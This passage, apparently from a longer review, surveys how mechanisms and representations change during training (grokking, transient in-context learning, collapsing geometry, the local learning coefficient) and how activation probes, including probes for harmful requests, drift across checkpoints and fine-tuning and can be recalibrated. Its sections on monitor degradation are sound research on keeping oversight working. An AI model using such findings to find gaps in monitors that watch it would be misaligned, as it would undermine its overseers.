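- excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

The second measure works because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, and losing five of them does little damage.

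| Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | high | falls | memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises | building the Fourier solution |
| 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | removing the memorised answers |

A researcher who examined the network at step 1,400 would have found memorised answers. One algorithm was then replacing another, but neither the training loss nor the test loss would have given the researcher a reason to look again before step 9,400.

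Weight decay caused the replacement. It favours the Fourier solution once it has formed because that solution works with smaller weights than the memorised one. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. A stand-in trained without regularisation could therefore keep the first solution indefinitely. Training settings can also affect which general solution a network finds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier findings that one-layer transformers use far fewer frequencies than networks with only MLP layers, and that different settings led to different circuits.

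The progress measures explain the change in hindsight, because they use the five frequencies found in the final network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when such a transition will happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of Fourier features to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which random initial weights give some parts of a network a head start. If this is right, the initial weights may help predict which frequencies the final network will use.

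### In-context learning that fades

In grokking, a general solution replaces a narrow one, but the opposite can also happen. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes 12-layer transformers trained to label images of handwritten characters. The network saw eight labeled images and then a ninth to label, and three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either find a matching image and copy its label (in-context learning) or remember the label (in-weights learning).

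To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the network on sequences that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, so that remembered labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Most of these experiments ran for 50 million steps. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used identical settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so in-context learning looked permanent.

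Deeper networks did not consistently keep in-context learning for longer. Its decline was slower when there were more characters to learn, and when some characters were much more common than others, as some words are in natural language. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether, at least for as long as training ran. The penalty helped when applied to the MLP layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only to attention. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorised labels, which earlier work had located in the MLP layers.

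### The same heads in a different algorithm

A follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), traced the change to individual layers. It used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, 12,800 classes of characters, and only two labelled images before the query. The study found that the final strategy was a hybrid. The network's weights store which label belongs to the query image, but the network can output that label only if it appears somewhere in the context, regardless of which image it follows.

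One test swapped the two labels in the context. A network using in-context learning gives the swapped label, while one using the hybrid strategy gives the label from training. In-context learning dominated at first, the two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the hybrid strategy dominated after that.

The early strategy used an induction circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. During the transition, the first-layer heads began to attend to their own position instead. The second-layer heads hardly changed, and still attended to a label and copied it to the output. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues put the final weights of the second layer and the output matrix into each earlier checkpoint. Once the induction circuit had formed, the network behaved almost exactly as it had with its own weights.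 When they kept the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint and took the remaining weights from later checkpoints, the network still behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint.

The second-layer heads kept their function here while the algorithm around them changed, which is nearly the reverse of indirect object identification in Pythia, where the broad algorithm lasted and the heads changed. A list of these heads made from an early checkpoint would miss none of them in the final network, and ablating them there would confirm that they still matter. It would still be wrong to conclude that the final network learns from the examples in its context. Accuracy on the training task would not reveal this mistake, because the early and final strategies both give the right answer there.

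The slower strategy also helped the faster one form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when it started with the final network's second layer and output matrix. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". This interaction could explain why in-context learning appears even though it disappears later in training.

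They also built a simplified mathematical model of the two strategies, which suggested that in-context learning would last if it did the task as well as the other strategy. To test this, they made the matching image in the context identical to the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted, with no sign of decline in a 12-layer network either. A small difference in the training data can therefore determine whether an early mechanism lasts, and a stand-in trained on slightly simpler data might keep a mechanism that the final model loses.

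### Meaningful geometry as a passing stage

Representations can be temporary too. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on toy languages in which each input has only one correct next word. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identification number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The model must answer with one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

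The researchers measured the similarity of inputs i and j in the last layer as

Gᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ

where h is the activation vector of an input. They then calculated how well these similarities correlated with two patterns, one based on how many attributes two inputs share (2, 1 or 0) and one based only on whether they have the same label. The correlation with shared attributes peaked early, at close to 1 in some models, and the pattern was clearly visible after 30 passes through the data. It then weakened over 10,000 passes, while the correlation with labels grew. Larger models went further in both directions.

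The end state is the one neural collapse theory predicts for balanced labels. Inputs with the same label get the same representation, and different labels end up equally far apart. With eight labels, the cosine between any two of them is −1/7, whatever their colours and shapes. The collapse was less complete in the other two languages. In one with nested grammar, the categories were still faintly visible at the end, most clearly in narrow models. In the colour-and-shape language, earlier layers could keep the categories after the last layer had mostly lost them.

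An accurate probe might not reveal this change. A linear classifier can separate any four of eight equally spaced points from the other four, so a newly trained probe for "red" could succeed at the end of training as well as early on, but at the end it would succeed just as well for an arbitrary group of four labels. Zhao and colleagues could detect the change because they compared distances between inputs.

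### The local learning coefficient

In all these experiments, the researchers knew or worked out what to look for. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tested a measure that can signal a change inside a model without a description of the model's mechanisms. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same output.

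The measure describes how much freedom the weights have to vary without making the loss worse. Suppose the loss has a minimum at certain weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The constants c and m also depend on the shape of the loss, and m equals 1 in simple cases. For example, if a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A model with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precise values.

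For a real network, the researchers take many small random steps from a checkpoint's weights w, keep the samples close to w, and calculate

λ̂ = nβ · [average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w]

n is the number of data points, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low-loss weights. The points where the estimate levels off mark the boundaries between training stages.

One of their two networks was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers, trained on natural text. It went through five stages:

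| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | common phrases of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any induction. This suggests that connections between heads could be an earlier sign of the circuit than attention patterns, though Hoogland and colleagues knew from the later circuit which heads to examine.

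Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, the other network learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. From then until step 320,000, the coefficient fell, and the network got better at typical inputs but worse at unusually large ones. Many of the weights in its final normalisation step shrank to zero over the same period. A robustness test at step 40,000 would therefore have overstated the final network's robustness.

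The evidence for the coefficient is still preliminary. It is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one, though the estimates were stable in practice. The stages coincide with changes in the networks, but no experiment showed that one causes the other. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out, in the discussion of Hoogland and colleagues' earlier research proposal, that the theory describes ideal Bayesian learning and that its relation to ordinary training had not been established.

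The researcher John Wentworth argued that phase changes are the crucial points to detect, because change between them is slow enough for an outside observer to see where behaviour is heading. A network trained on modular addition contradicts the second part of this claim. It formed a new algorithm gradually, but an observer who watched only its behaviour would have seen no sign of this until the end.

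### Does further training rule out explanations?

Comparing the mechanisms of two checkpoints is straightforward only if each checkpoint has one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this condition holds in networks small enough to search exhaustively. A typical network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and learned a logic gate such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

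The researchers counted explanations in two ways. The first method found every circuit, meaning a part of the network that produces the right outputs on its own, and then every way of assigning logic gates to the circuit's neurons that fits their activations. The second method started from every formula for the gate the network computes, up to a certain length, and looked for neurons that correspond to the formula's intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the formula always had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding neurons. In one XOR network, the first method found 85 circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

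Such numbers may arise because the networks had not finished learning. Méloux and colleagues tested this by stopping training at different losses, from 0.1 down to 0.000001, and found that further training did little to single out one explanation. With the first method, networks stopped at 0.1 had fewer circuits and fewer interpretations per circuit than the others, and training below the next cutoff made no further difference. With the second, the number of matching formulas fell modestly once the loss was 0.00001 or less, but the number of places in the network that matched each formula did not change.

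So if two researchers explain an early and a late checkpoint differently, the model has not necessarily changed, because both explanations may fit both checkpoints. It is worth testing each explanation on the other checkpoint before concluding that training replaced a mechanism. The experiment compared the number of explanations at each cutoff but did not check whether the same ones still applied, so it does not show how often an explanation still holds after further training.

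It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. A logic gate with two inputs has only four possible cases, which leaves room for many explanations. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. But widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number found by the first method from 38 to 910,000. Language models are much larger, which may increase the number of explanations, but they are also trained on far more varied data, which may reduce it.

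### What carries over to data seen once

Language models see most of their training text only once, while most of these networks saw the same examples many times. The modular addition network had seen each training pair about 10,000 times before it generalised. A model trained in a single pass has no fixed set of examples to memorise perfectly, so grokking in this strict form should not occur. Nanda and colleagues' results support this. With enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both losses dropped sharply together.

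The sharp drop has a counterpart in language models in the phase change when induction heads form. Memorising first has a partial counterpart too, in that the small language models that Muckatira and colleagues studied handled grammar in familiar phrases before they handled it in new ones. Models can memorise common phrases even in a single pass through the training data, because those phrases recur many times.

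Later mechanisms also replace early ones in language models. For example, the Pythia models prefer the wrong name early in training, and some of their induction heads later become function vector heads. But Pythia's ability to learn from examples did not fade when those heads changed. In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that no one had yet documented such fading in large language models. They suggested that the uneven frequency of words in natural language may prevent it, and that weight decay may also help.

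The difference between one pass over the training data and many is also less sharp for in-context learning than for modular addition. In the 2025 experiment, the sequences were random combinations of images, so very few can have occurred twice, but the images and their labels did recur. After 20 million sequences, each of the 256,000 images had been the query about 80 times on average. Text is similar, because names and facts recur in new sentences. Remembered facts could therefore compete with in-context learning even in a model that never sees the same document twice.

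The first stages in Hoogland and colleagues' language model occur in much the same order as in Pythia. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia also learns simple word statistics before most of its features form, and in both cases induction heads form later than these statistics. The local learning coefficient still needs testing on larger models.

There is less reason to expect the temporary geometry in language models. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for fresh data. Complete collapse also requires about as many dimensions as labels, but a language model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. Evidence from Pythia suggests the opposite pattern, at least for subject-verb agreement. The features that mattered early in training responded to particular words, while those that mattered later responded to broader grammatical classes.

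However, repeated data may make the toy results more relevant. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on far more data than is optimal for their size, sometimes repeating it, because small models are cheaper to run. Researchers who test such a model for in-context learning partway through training should test it again at the end, even if the loss has kept falling.

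## Probes fitted at one checkpoint and used at a later one

Developers may want to keep using a probe while a model is training, for example to check how it represents harmful requests. At each new checkpoint, they can either fit the probe again or apply the old one unchanged. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call these refitted and frozen probes. A refitted probe tests whether the information is still in the activations, and a frozen probe also tests whether it is still in the same place.

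### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two activations, x and y. At an early checkpoint, x is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, while y is 1 for questions and −1 for statements. A probe can detect French by checking whether the first activation is positive. Further training rotates the activations by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x).

| Text | Early activations | Later activations | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
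|---|---|---|---|---|
| French question | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | English (wrong) | French |
| French statement | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | French | French |
| English question | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | English | English |
| English statement | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | French (wrong) | English |

The frozen probe classifies half the texts correctly, which is no better than guessing, because the first activation now separates statements from questions. The refitted probe uses the second activation instead and classifies every text correctly.

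Smaller rotations do less harm. After a rotation by an angle θ, the first activation equals

x cos θ − y sin θ

and its sign still depends only on x as long as θ is below 45 degrees.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity between checkpoints, ignores rotation, so it cannot show whether a fixed readout, such as a probe, will still work at a later checkpoint.

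### Readable information can grow or shrink

Refitted probes often improve during pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the error of refitted truth probes in Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the main pretraining stage. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models prompts that paired several names with tasks, then asked for one name's task. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of refitted probes at identifying the right task rose from 26 to 97 percent over pretraining, but Pythia-410M showed no clear rise. In Wilam's code model, refitted probes stayed nearly perfect while the most responsive neurons changed.

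Refitted probes can also get worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which rewards successful answers. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while refitted probes fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. The rest may reflect information lost during training, although they found no clear trend in refitted probes in another measurement, apparently from the same run.

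### Predicting test scores during pretraining

The best evidence that a frozen probe can last through most of pretraining comes from Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They wanted to estimate how well a model in training does on benchmarks without having it write out its answers. Their probes take a question and predict the model's pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. To obtain the true values, they sampled eight answers to each question and calculated

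pass@1 = number of correct answers / 8

The questions came from six benchmarks covering mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge.

The more successful design, the submodel probe, is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every layer of the main model. Its k-th layer computes

Zₖ = Decoderₖ(Zₖ₋₁ + WₖHₖ)

Here Zₖ is the probe's own state, Hₖ is the main model's hidden state at layer k, and Wₖ is a learned matrix that converts Hₖ to the probe's width. A last step turns the state at the final token into a number between 0 and 1.

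The other design uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to a weight matrix W of the main model. The layer then computes (W + AB)x instead of Wx. Training adjusts A and B until the altered model predicts pass@1.

Liu and colleagues counted a question as solved if its pass@1 was at least 0.5, and evaluated the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

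AUROC = P(a random solved question gets a higher score than a random unsolved one)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model and probe | Fitted at step | AUROC there | AUROC at the last checkpoint tested | AUROC there of a later probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, submodel | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 (step 1,400,000) |
| Olmo 3 7B, LoRA | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.632 (step 1,400,000) |
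| Apertus 8B, submodel | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.7425 | 0.786 (last checkpoint) |
| Olmo 3 32B, submodel | 100,000 | – | 0.747 | 0.757 (step 600,000) |

The main pretraining stage of Olmo 3 7B lasted about 1.41 million steps, according to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), so step 200,000 is 14 percent of the way through. The submodel probe fitted at that step performed almost as well at the end, and one fitted much later did only slightly better. The LoRA probe's performance fell most of the way to chance. Liu and colleagues explain that the LoRA matrices, A and B, were adjustments to particular weights, which training then changed.

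The method saves time only if the probe is reused. Preparing a probe took 8.4 hours, mostly to sample answers for its training set, whereas running the benchmarks on a checkpoint took 0.78 hours. Fitting a new probe at every checkpoint would take more than ten times as long as running the benchmarks. Applying a frozen probe takes only 0.05 hours per checkpoint, so reusing one saves time overall from the twelfth checkpoint onwards.

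### The ranking lasts but the level drifts

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every prediction were 0.2 too high. In Apertus, the mean squared error of the probe fitted at step 400,000 rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the end of training. A probe fitted at the end had an error of 0.109, so about half the increase came from using an old probe.

The probe may also be recognising hard questions more than tracking the model. Questions that are hard for a model at step 200,000 are probably still among the harder ones later, which would be enough to keep the AUROC high. One experiment suggests this. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Olmo 3 7B at step 800,000, which lowered its average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, yet the AUROC of the four probes they tried stayed at 0.75 to 0.76. Comparing these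 probes with one that uses only the question's text would show how much they depend on the model being tested.

### Failure within 1,500 steps

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much faster drift, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three seeds. The paper is mainly about written explanations of activations and describes this experiment only briefly. The models seem to be its small transformers, which have eight layers and 256 activations per token position and were trained on stories built from templates. The paper's probes for these models read story details such as the place or an object.

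The information was still there, however. Dingeto paired about 7,000 activations h′ from the changed model with the corresponding activations h from the original one, and fitted an affine map between them:

h ≈ Ah′ + b

where A is a matrix and b is a vector. The standard method is to choose A and b so that they minimise

Σᵢ ‖Ah′ᵢ + b − hᵢ‖²

This requires running the same texts through both models, but it doesn't require labels. Applying the old probes to Ah′ + b restored their performance in all nine cases. These cases seem to be three later checkpoints and six pairs of models with different seeds.

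The corrected probe is itself a linear probe. If the old one computes w · h + c, the new one computes

w · (Ah′ + b) + c = (Aᵀw) · h′ + (w · b + c)

so the map replaces the direction w with Aᵀw and adjusts the constant. In the two-dimensional example, A turns the activations back by 90 degrees and w = (1, 0) becomes Aᵀw = (0, 1), which is the refitted probe.

Rotation alone recovered only about half the lost accuracy in Dingeto's experiment. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or mixing directions in 16 to 64 dimensions. These proportions come from three pairs of models, only one of which compares two checkpoints of the same run, so they could easily differ elsewhere. Larger models also need more data, because fitting the map without further constraints takes at least one more paired example than the model has activations per position, or 4,097 examples for a model with 4,096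 activations.

Before realignment, the probes performed at chance on models from other seeds. This counts against Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the link between hidden states and correct answers depends on the architecture and not on particular weights. Liu and colleagues tested their probes only on later checkpoints of the same run.

Realignment cannot help if the information has disappeared. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an additional loss that made it easy for a probe to tell whether certain words had occurred recently, then continued training without that loss. For one group of words, the AUROC of refitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000. The AUROC was 0.77 for a comparison model never trained with the additional loss.

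### Milder drift in larger models

Dingeto cites Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) as a parallel result in larger models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). But Duan studied finished models after brief fine-tuning, not further pretraining, and the probes degraded much less. Across the kinds of fine-tuning tested, the median AUROC of frozen linear probes fell by 0.04 to 0.06, and 14 percent of the probes ended below 0.70. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, had almost no effect.

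Refitting recovered a median of 98 percent of the loss in the 42 cases where Duan tried it. A map fitted without labels recovered at least half the loss, and often more, in all 111 cases that needed repair. Probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning. Maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the method depends on matching texts.

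Probes can catch noticeably fewer harmful requests after a model update even when their AUROC falls only slightly. Across all updates, including quantization, the median AUROC of the probes for harmful requests fell by only 0.024. But at a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by 10 percentage points.

### Angles to fixed texts

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They describe each text x by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed texts a₁ to aₖ, called anchors:

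r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

Rotating all the activations leaves these angles unchanged, so a frozen probe that takes the angles as input would still have worked after the rotation in the example. A new model only has to process the anchors once, and the anchors don't need labels.

Ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and the same width. Probes based on anchors transferred well. On general-knowledge questions, a probe fitted on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of a probe fitted on the large model itself. A probe fitted and tested on the small model reached only 0.682, so a small model can yield a useful probe for a larger one even when the probe works poorly on the small model.

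The method sometimes fails without warning. Probes for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while probes fitted on that model scored 0.79. Bakker and Louizos also found that anchors made probes more robust to fine-tuning, but they did not test pretraining checkpoints.

### Why one probe lasted and another failed

The number of steps alone cannot explain the difference, since the Olmo probe lasted for more than a million steps and Dingeto's probes failed within 1,500. How far training had progressed probably matters more. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions in Pythia turn sharply around step 1,000 and more slowly afterwards. Liu and colleagues fitted their first probe at step 200,000, while some of Dingeto's main runs on small models lasted only 3,000 steps, so 1,500 more could be a large part of their training. The learning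 rate could also matter, but neither paper varied it. Model size may matter too, as Olmo 3 7B is roughly a thousand times as large as Dingeto's small models.

The probes also predict different things. Many properties of a question indicate its difficulty, and most stay relevant throughout training, whereas the place named in a story is a single detail that a probe may read from a few directions. Duan's results fit this explanation, because the most fragile probes were those for personal information, which detect specific details in the text.

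The submodel probe also has the advantage of combining many layers, but its matrices Wₖ are fixed, so a large rotation in every layer would scramble its input too. Its success suggests that at least some layers of Olmo 3 kept compatible coordinates after step 200,000. These may be mainly the early layers, since a version that read only the first eight of the 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.70 at the checkpoint where it was fitted. Simple linear probes scored only 0.58 on this task at their own checkpoint, so the study cannot show whether a linear probe would keep working at later ones. Freezing a linear probe for a specific detail at step 200,000 and testing it on later checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

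### What to recalibrate

Dingeto concludes that anyone who monitors a model in training with probes needs a fixed procedure for recalibrating them, and Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning. The experiments suggest the following steps:

1. Save the original checkpoint, or its activations on several thousand texts, because an affine map needs something to align to.
2. At each new checkpoint, test the frozen probe on a small labelled set.
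3. If its AUROC has fallen, fit a map on unlabelled text and test the probe again.
4. If that fails, refit the probe with labels. If the refitted probe also fails, the information is gone or a probe of this kind can no longer read it.
5. Reset the threshold for raising an alarm even if the AUROC has held up, since the level of the scores can drift while their order stays the same.

Refitting a probe near the end of training may be worthwhile even if the old one still works. In Olmo 3 7B, the error of refitted truth probes fell another 30 percent, from 0.151 to 0.105, during the short second stage of pretraining. Realignment may miss much of this improvement because it is designed to recover what the old probe could detect.

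## Base-model findings after learning-rate decay and fine-tuning

Most of the studies so far end with pretraining, but models in everyday use go through several more stages. Near the end of pretraining, developers lower the learning rate, often while switching to more carefully selected text. They then train the resulting base model on example instructions and responses (supervised fine-tuning), often on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and increasingly by reinforcement learning. So a base model is itself a stand-in for the chat model people use. "Final" here means the model after the last stage a study covers.

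### Learning-rate decay

The loss drops sharply during the decay, so the model must change internally. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, by Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, looks for these changes. They trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps, almost all at a constant learning rate, and then lowered the rate to zero over the next 6,600. All the training text came from the same collection, so a change of data cannot explain the results.

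Every 1,000 steps during the learning-rate decay, Dremov and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict the next token. The probes improved throughout the decay, and those on the last layers improved most. This is weak evidence about where the model changed, because the last layers feed most directly into the output, which was also improving. Dremov and colleagues write that the experiment led to no useful conclusions and that it remains unclear what changes mechanistically during the decay.

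They did find a change in what the model remembers. Before the decay, it predicted recently seen text better than older text. Afterwards, it did not predict the last batches any better than older text, because the learning rate was close to zero when it saw them. A study of which passages a mid-run checkpoint has memorised would therefore partly measure which ones it saw last.

The outcome of the decay also depends on how it is done. The researchers repeated it from the same checkpoint with the text in different orders, averaged the weights of the resulting models, and compared the losses with that of a reference model trained for longer:

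average loss − reference loss = (loss of the averaged model − reference loss) + (average loss − loss of the averaged model)

They call the first bracket bias and the second variance. Schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer had lower bias but higher variance, so their models ended up further apart. A researcher who finishes a mid-run checkpoint with a short decay gets one of several possible models. Comparing the circuits of a few of them would show whether the differences matter for interpretability.

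In larger models, the training data usually changes when the learning rate falls, which makes their effects hard to separate. Truth probes in Olmo 3 7B improved during the second stage of pretraining, but that stage also used different text. Wilam's code model has a branch with a falling learning rate, but its checkpoints are too close together to show whether neurons settle. A developer could separate the two effects by continuing training from one checkpoint in four ways, combining the old or new text with a constant or falling learning rate, and running the same analysis on all four.

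### How many dimensions a model uses

One measure covers every stage from early pretraining to reinforcement learning. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, recorded the last layer's activations at the last token of many texts and calculated their effective rank:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. The effective rank is 2 if the variance is split equally between two directions, and 1.38 if 90 percent of it lies along one of them. A second measure, α, describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, assuming that the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to i^−α. A larger α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

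In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, the loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank did not:

- while the learning rate was rising, the activations collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text;
- the effective rank then grew two- to threefold, as the models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short phrases in the training data;
- finally, the variance became more concentrated again, and most of the improvement on factual questions came in this period.

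OLMo-2 7B later went through further expansion and compression, so the effective rank alone does not reveal how far training has progressed.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model. Compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had as many dimensions as classes. Neither condition holds in language models, where some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The explanation is therefore plausible, though transformers are far from linear.

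After pretraining, whether effective rank rose or fell depended on the type of training. Li and colleagues found that in Tülu 3.1, a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B, it rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the model was more likely after reinforcement learning than before it to find a correct answer within 16 attempts, but less likely to find one within 256. The researchers suggest that the fall in rank narrows the range of solutions the model tries. The evidence is correlational and comes from a single sequence of training stages.

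Effective rank is also a poor guide to whether a particular finding still holds. In Pythia 1B, removing the ten directions with the most variance only changed accuracy on a science test from 83.8 to 84.9 percent. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5 percent, about chance. Effective rank can therefore change a lot because of directions the model hardly needs for a task.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a series of OLMo-2 1B checkpoints on each of two datasets and had a language model compare the answers. The win rate of the models fine-tuned on the first dataset fell from 14 to 9 percent as pretraining went on. They conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. If so, a trial on an early checkpoint may show less of an effect from that choice than a fully trained model would.

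### A circuit that grows

Circuits seem to survive fine-tuning better than they survive pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which a model reads where seven objects are ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and then completes "Box F contains the".

Path patching revealed a circuit of 72 heads in the base model Llama-7B. One group of heads gathers information at the earlier mention of the box. A second group determines the position of the correct object, a third passes this position to the last token, and a fourth uses it to attend to the object and copy it. The model therefore tracks the object mainly by its position in the text rather than by the label of its box.

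They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average and leaving the MLP layers intact.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

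Random sets of the same size scored no more than 1 percent. The groups of heads also kept their functions, so fine-tuning preserved the algorithm as well as the components. But when Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The base circuit contained at most 72 of those 175 heads, a recall of 41 percent. A list of heads from the base model is therefore reliable but incomplete, and ablating only those heads in Goat might leave much of the circuit in place.

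To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers patched activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B on the same input. Replacing the outputs of the heads that copy the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This also shows that the models encode the information in compatible ways, even though fine-tuning could have rotated the representation.

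The base model could already do this task fairly well, and two of the three models were fine-tuned only on arithmetic. The result is therefore limited evidence about abilities that a base model lacks, or about longer and broader fine-tuning.

### Old dictionaries in new models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a broader test because they cover many features at once. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of base models and used them to reconstruct the chat models' activations. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions gave nearly the same loss as using reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model.

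Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base model failed on the fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B (version 1), whose weights fine-tuning had changed unusually much. SAEs also failed on a few very large activations, mostly at line breaks and at the token that marks the start of a text. These activations made up less than 1 percent of positions, but Kissane and colleagues had to exclude them from most tests. Training the Mistral SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed the problem, while training a new SAE takes 800 million.

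Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six newer pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, at three depths each. The share of variance that the base SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5 percent when the text changed from ordinary to chat, and by only another 2 to 3 percent when the model changed from base to chat. The older result has therefore held up, and most of the loss comes from the change in text rather than the change in model.

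Galichin and colleagues show that similar activations are only part of the reason a base model's SAE transfers to the chat model. Kissane and colleagues had taken successful transfer as a sign that the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues selected the 13 to 17 percent of tokens where the activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the base SAE's error in reconstructing the chat activations was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The Jaccard overlap between the two models' sets of active features was just 0.1 to 0.5.

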